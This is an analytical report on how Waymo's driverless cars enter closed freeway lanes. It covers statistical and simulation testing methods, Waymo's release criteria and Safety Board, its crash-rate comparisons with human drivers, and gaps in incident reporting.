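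Waymo has not published such a count, and its figure of more than 10,000 work zones a day includes city streets. If one in a hundred of those work zones were a closed freeway lane, which is a guess, the fleet would meet 100 a day. The eight incursions would then have come from about 3,700 encounters, or one in every 460, and it would take about 13,900 encounters without an incursion to show a tenfold cut in that rate. Waymo could replace the guess with the real number.

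If the target is a number of encounters, Waymo could also reach it sooner by looking for closures. Fifty cars with specialists at the wheel, each passing ten closures a night, would collect 13,900 encounters in 28 nights. The cars would have to spread out, since 50 cars passing the same ten closures would add little. The specialists would also take over before a car entered a closed lane, so engineers would have to work out what the car would have done otherwise. Kalra and Paddock note that developers already analyze test drives this way.

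### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulated encounters are cheaper and put nobody in danger, but the rule of three still applies if they are chosen at random. After 2,000 simulated runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15 percent, or about one in 670 runs. More efficient methods focus on the conditions most likely to cause failures.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two such methods on the planning software of a commercial driverless truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. A simple planner common in academic research crashed in 40.1 percent of its random runs, so a method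 that finds failures in simple software may struggle with a commercial system.

The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains a second program to choose the errors. The program earns a better score for causing a crash and for using errors that are likely to occur. After 1,000 training runs, it made the truck crash in 94.6 percent of 300 evaluation runs. This rate measures how well the search worked, not how often the truck would crash on a road.

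The second method starts from random patterns of error, keeps the 30 percent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats the process. It caused nine crashes in 300 evaluation runs, and its error patterns were more varied and more likely to occur in practice than the first method's. The first method tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, which is a serious weakness if engineers want to know whether a fix works for more than one layout.

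Both methods depend on the assumed errors. Warner and colleagues let the estimated position vary at random, with a typical error along the road of 1 meter plus 2 percent of the distance to the other vehicle. They intended this as a limit that real sensors should stay within, so they didn't have to measure any particular sensor. But treating a line of cones as unrelated objects is a different kind of error. To search for incursions, engineers would have to include missed cones, misread signs and wrong judgments about which side is closed, because the search couldn't find the error behind the real incursions if they left it out.

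A search can also create situations that no driver could handle. In four of the nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that pushing surrounding vehicles to such extremes gives highly misleading results. In a test of lane closures, for example, a truck that swerves into a Waymo at the last moment may leave it no safe choice except the closed lane.

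### From failures to a failure rate

Engineers learn what to correct by finding failures, but a regulator also needs to know how often those failures would happen. Importance sampling can estimate this by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then giving each failure less weight to compensate.

Suppose that at one closure in 1,000, a truck hides half the cones at night. An engineer runs 1,000 simulations and includes this condition in half of them. The condition is then 500 times as common in the test as on the road, so each failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the car enters the closed lane in 50 of those 500 runs, the weighted total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 runs, or one failure per 10,000 closures. Random simulation would need 10,000 runs on average to produce one such failure.

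The estimate assumes that trucks hide the cones at one closure in 1,000. If they hide them at one in 100, the true rate is ten times as high. The estimate also leaves out failures the engineer didn't think to look for. Even if the car stays out in all 500 ordinary runs, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent in those conditions, 60 times the estimate for the hidden cones. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) raises a similar concern about search methods, which usually cover a limited part of the possible failures.

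Newer versions adjust the sampling as they go. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) uses a mix of sampling patterns, which helps when a system can fail in several separate ways. In its numerical examples, the method accurately estimated failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000 with fairly small samples.

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. For an incursion, these might be coming within a meter of the cones, then crossing the line, then continuing for more than a second. If the probabilities are 1/20, 1/20 and 1/25, each can be estimated with a few hundred runs, and multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. This works best when the failure develops gradually. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, the car's path may give no warning, so engineers would do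 better to track the probability the software assigns to a closure.

The number of simulated scenarios can also overstate how much has been tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of scenarios in which only four were distinct and 48 others repeated them with irrelevant objects changed. This is the Burlingame problem again, since near-copies of one lane closure are not independent tests.

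### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator can reduce the amount of real driving needed if its results closely match what happens on the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) describes how researchers can reconstruct real drives in the simulator, measure how closely the two sets of results agree, and then use a larger number of simulated drives to make the estimate for the road more precise. For one measure of distance at intersections, 138 real events combined with simulation gave the same precision as 807 real events alone.

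That saving depended on a correlation of 0.995 between simulator and road results, where 1 is a perfect match. With a correlation of 0.5, the method could reduce the variance, a measure of uncertainty, by at most a quarter. Distances are also easier to compare than incursions, because every drive provides distances and almost none includes an incursion. Waymo could instead compare how close its real and simulated cars come to the cones, or how early they begin to merge, but it would still need evidence that these measures predict incursions.

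### Staged closures

A company can also build lane closures on a test track, or on a stretch of freeway the road agency has shut. Testing with real cones and sensors avoids relying on a simulator to reproduce them correctly. The company can vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the position of the arrow board, and have a test vehicle merge beside the car to recreate the conflict between cones and traffic.

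Staging works especially well for a known failure. Suppose engineers rebuild the Burlingame closure and the November software enters it half the time. A new version with the same fault would have only about one chance in 1,000 of staying out ten times in a row, so ten good runs would be strong evidence that the new version handles that layout. Running the old version also checks the staging. If it never enters the rebuilt closure, the engineers have probably missed whatever caused the original incursions, and good results from the new software are weak evidence that the fix works.

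Staged tests are much less useful for estimating how often cars would fail across all closures. After 300 different layouts without an incursion, the upper limit on the failure rate would still be 1 percent, even if the layouts were a fair sample of real ones. The tests would probably miss a fault that appears at one closure in 5,000.

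## What do Waymo's safety tests and crash figures say about closed lanes?

Waymo's crash figures provide almost no information about how its cars handle closed freeway lanes. They cover only crashes on surface streets, and none of the 24 incursions in the company's two freeway recalls involved a collision. The tests Waymo runs before releasing software are more relevant, because one of them can measure how often a car obeys a traffic rule when the rule applies. Waymo has not published results from that test for closed lanes.

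### How Waymo decides that software is ready

Waymo's standard for releasing software is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which allows for some remaining risk as long as it is low enough. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company builds a safety case to show that its software meets this standard.

Waymo (2023) sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle, its sensors and its computers. Behavioral hazards come from how the car drives. Operational hazards come from the service around the car, including remote assistance. A closed lane could involve all three. A camera might not pick out a distant cone, the software might detect the cones and still steer the car between them, or a remote worker might give bad advice.

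Waymo tests its software in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The company does not appear to have published results for a simulated or staged freeway lane closure.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, describes twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release. Some cover how the cars drive, and others cover whether engineers have completed work such as hazard analyses and cybersecurity reviews. None mentions work zones, but several could apply to them. The right-hand column below is an inference from the paper's description of each criterion.

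| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What it could reveal about closed lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, plus violations per mile or success rates per encounter | The rate of incursions, if Waymo includes closed lanes among the rules it prioritizes |
| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers | Little, if the closed lane is empty |
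| Collision avoidance | How the car responds when another road user causes a conflict | Whether a merging vehicle can push the car through the cones |
| High-severity assessment | Foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone | The danger to a road crew in the car's path |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst result each software bug could plausibly have | How serious an incursion could have been, even if nobody was hurt |
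| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | How often the car stops at cones when it should continue |

The rules-of-the-road criterion is the closest match, because it can include a success rate per encounter. But Waymo calculates these rates only for "prioritized" behaviors, and it hasn't disclosed whether those behaviors before April 2026 included staying out of closed lanes.

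Waymo also keeps its targets private, so outsiders can't tell what rate of incursions would have stopped a release. Waymo (2025) notes that companies have no agreed way of deciding when a driverless car is ready. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should discuss more precisely what to measure before they agree on minimum targets.

Two of the criteria can conflict at a line of cones. If a car stops because it can't tell which lane is open, that may count against the release under impeded progress, which gives particular attention to stops near high-speed roads. If it drives through the cones instead, that may count against the release under the rules of the road. Both criteria are reasonable, but the balance between their targets could influence whether an uncertain car stops or keeps going.

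Waymo's method for grading bugs is stricter than its public comments on the incursions suggest. A bug that sends a car into an empty work zone should rank as serious under this method, because workers could plausibly have been there. After California's order, however, Waymo stressed that the incidents on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV's finding of an imminent hazard is closer to Waymo's internal method, because it concerned what could happen next.

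### Who approves a release and who can restrict it

A technical expert owns each criterion and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approved the targets in advance, then makes the decision.

The board considers all the criteria together, and none automatically takes priority. A single event has blocked or restricted a deployment in the past, according to Favarò and colleagues, but one poor result rarely decides the outcome. Software that did badly at closed lanes could therefore pass if the board found the overall risk acceptable. Any individual risk that stays above "very low" after engineers try to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline, so Waymo may have had a formal record of the incursion problem well before November.

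The board can also limit its approval by excluding some driving conditions, introducing the software gradually, capping the fleet's miles and dividing those miles among cities. Waymo separately reviews whether its operations and incident procedures can support a new kind of service. The paper gives the expansion to freeways as an example but does not describe what that review required.

Waymo sets mileage caps, so it should know how much its driving grew between the summer and autumn of 2026. That figure would help show whether more driving explains the autumn incursions.

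A gradual release works well for catching faults that appear every few hours, but it is a weak test for incursions. Suppose Waymo spreads an update that has no effect on incursions evenly across the fleet over two weeks. At the October rate of about 0.22 incursions a day, the updated cars would average 1.5 incursions in that time and have a 22 percent chance of none. The June release was an even weaker test, because Waymo was still restricting freeway driving for the first nine of its 14 days.

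Waymo can also count evidence from earlier releases toward approval if it considers that evidence still relevant, which saves a great deal of repeated testing. But if reviewers relied on the summer's freeway driving to approve software for the autumn, that evidence may have come from a period when the cars met few closures.

After a release, Waymo's Field Safety program looks for new risks and can suspend all or part of the service. The Field Safety Committee, which restricted freeway driving in April and May, presumably belongs to this program, though Favarò and colleagues don't mention a committee by that name.

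*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) also describes using this monitoring to check whether the cars meet the standards on which Waymo based its approval. The spring incursions should have prompted such a check. Waymo may have had no target for closed lanes, or the cars may have missed the target it set. The target may also have allowed about that many incursions, in which case it needed changing. Waymo has not disclosed which was true.

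The Safety Board approves software and, as the June recall filing shows, decides whether a problem found later requires a recall. To reduce bias, Waymo assigns the safety case to a team that did not develop or run the tests, and has another independent reviewer examine it. That reviewer is also internal, so the process Favarò and colleagues describe does not require outside approval.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

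Waymo published the figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes in a post on September 24, 2026. The data behind it are on Waymo's Safety Impact page, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The page compares Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

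| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle rear-ended another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |

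The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages on the page.

The 95 percent figure is based on only three crashes, so it is less precise than it looks. Waymo's charts show 95 percent confidence intervals as error bars. If the human rate is treated as exact, the usual calculation for three events gives a reduction of between about 85 and 99 percent. Even the lower figure would be a large improvement. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

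The human rates come from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then adjusts them to reflect the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. This adjustment raised the human rates by 18 to 29 percent in data through July 2024, according to release notes from Waymo (2025). The adjustment is sensible because busy districts have more crashes, but its size shows how much the result depends on the benchmark.

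Other choices in Waymo's comparison probably favor the human drivers. Police never hear about many human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this in its count of injury crashes but not in its counts of serious injuries or airbag deployments. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day with its mileage data, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. This would matter in any comparison of freeway work zones, because crews often close lanes at night.

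Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, have reached similar conclusions. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the descriptions in federal crash reports to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles.

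IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* found that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles. It used crash reports from the companies and some mileage data from Waymo, so it is an independent analysis of much of the same evidence.

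*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a separate comparison, based on insurance records over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer human-driven cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

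Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places and conditions studied.

### Why the crash record can miss incursions

Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers because it has only "limited" miles on them, and the human benchmark excludes them too. It isn't clear whether the 271.3 million total miles include freeway miles, but the comparison is meant to apply only to surface streets. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

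The crashes Waymo's cars avoid most often are also different from those likely on a freeway. Of the 841 injury crashes they are estimated to have avoided, 389 would have been between vehicles at intersections, which a freeway's main lanes don't have. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, which are a danger if a car brakes suddenly at a line of cones.

The main figure on Waymo's Safety Impact page, the reduction in serious crashes, was 94 percent in the earlier edition, which covers driving through March 2026. It rose to 95 percent in the later edition, which adds driving from the spring. The fleet drove another 50.7 million miles in that time, and the number of serious crashes stayed at three. That number could still rise, because Waymo doesn't count a serious crash until it has the police report.

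All 13 spring incursions happened in those three months. They would not have changed the figures even if they had happened on surface streets, because the cars didn't hit anything.

The average could also hide a high crash rate in work zones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousandth of Waymo's miles were in freeway work zones, and that its cars had serious crashes there at ten times the average human rate. Over 271.3 million miles, that would add about 0.6 serious crashes to the existing three. The overall reduction would fall only from 95 to 94 percent, even though the cars would be very dangerous to road crews.

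The 24 incursions without a collision are weak evidence that incursions are harmless. Even if the incursions were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12 percent per incursion. The danger also depends on how close the cars came to workers, which Waymo has not published.

Waymo's figures also combine every software version since its driverless service began, so they can't show whether the June update made the cars better at handling closures. The company says, correctly, that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes the results less certain.

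*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human-driven cars, so it doesn't need mileage data. This can show which types are relatively common, but not how often they happen. The method would also miss the incursions, because it only looks at cars that have crashed.

### What companies have to report

Federal crash reports also leave out most incursions. According to Waymo, the rules in force since June 16, 2025 require companies to report crashes that cause an injury, deploy an airbag or do more than $1,000 of damage. Crashes with less damage must also be reported if they involve only one vehicle or if the company's car strikes another vehicle or an object.

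Waymo might therefore have to report a car that broke a cone on its way into a closed lane, but not one that drove between two cones without hitting either, even if the second car was going faster and came closer to a worker.

California's reporting rules have a similar gap. The state's new police notices can fill it only if an officer sees the car enter the closed lane and files a notice.

The public therefore learns about most incursions from recall filings, which a company submits only after deciding that there is a safety defect. The first incursion in Waymo's autumn filing may have happened seven weeks before the filing date.

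Waymo discloses more about its crashes than federal rules require. NHTSA removes addresses from the crash descriptions it publishes, but Waymo includes them in its own downloadable data. Researchers can also download Waymo's mileage data and check its calculations. Waymo offers no similar file showing how many closed lanes its cars passed and how many they entered.

### How often human drivers enter closures

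Human drivers also enter closed lanes, so the number of Waymo incursions doesn't by itself show that its cars are worse. A fair comparison needs the human rate for the same kinds of closures. Waymo's benchmark can't provide that rate, because police crash reports don't include drivers who go past the cones and leave without hitting anything.

Deaths in work zones are a poor measure of how often drivers enter closed lanes. In the early 2020s, about 900 people a year died in crashes in US work zones, most of them drivers or passengers rather than workers. That total includes crashes in which nobody entered a closed lane, such as a truck hitting traffic queued at the work zone, and leaves out every incursion in which nobody died.

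Reports from road crews would be more useful, but calculating a rate would also require counting the vehicles that stayed out. If four drivers enter a closure in one night, the rate is one in 10,000 when 40,000 vehicles pass and one in 500 when 2,000 pass. Crews may miss vehicles that enter the closure far from where they are working.

Even if Waymo's cars and human drivers entered closed lanes at the same rate, the risk to a particular crew could differ. Human drivers may enter because they are drunk, distracted or lost, and one driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it, unless the closure is confusing. Waymo's cars share software, so a layout that misleads one may mislead the next, as apparently happened near Burlingame. A crew that has just seen one Waymo come through the cones therefore has more reason to expect another.

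### The dispute over crash rates as proof of safety

Philip Koopman's criticism of Waymo's quick fixes could be right even if Waymo's crash rate is low. A company can return to freeways with an inadequate fix and still have few crashes, either because its cars are good at avoiding collisions or because the closed lanes happened to be empty.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough should involve regulatory, legal and ethical questions as well as engineering. Net risk means the total harm from driverless cars compared with the harm from human drivers. That total can obscure the risk to people such as road crews, who didn't choose it and may gain little from the service.

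Waymo does not appear to have replied directly to Koopman's criticism of the freeway fixes, but its Safety Impact page answers some common objections, including that companies should wait until the technology is perfect. There, Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a strong argument against keeping all driverless cars off the road, but a weaker one against banning them only from freeways.

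Waymo's position on what crash data can show is closer to its critics' than its publicity suggests. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in its September post, but it explains on its Safety Impact page that the crash comparison isn't meant to establish whether the cars are "safe enough". It makes that judgment through its safety case and the review before each release, then uses the crash record as a check. By that reasoning, the results of that review would best answer concerns about closed lanes, including how often the cars stayed out of closed lanes before and after each fix.
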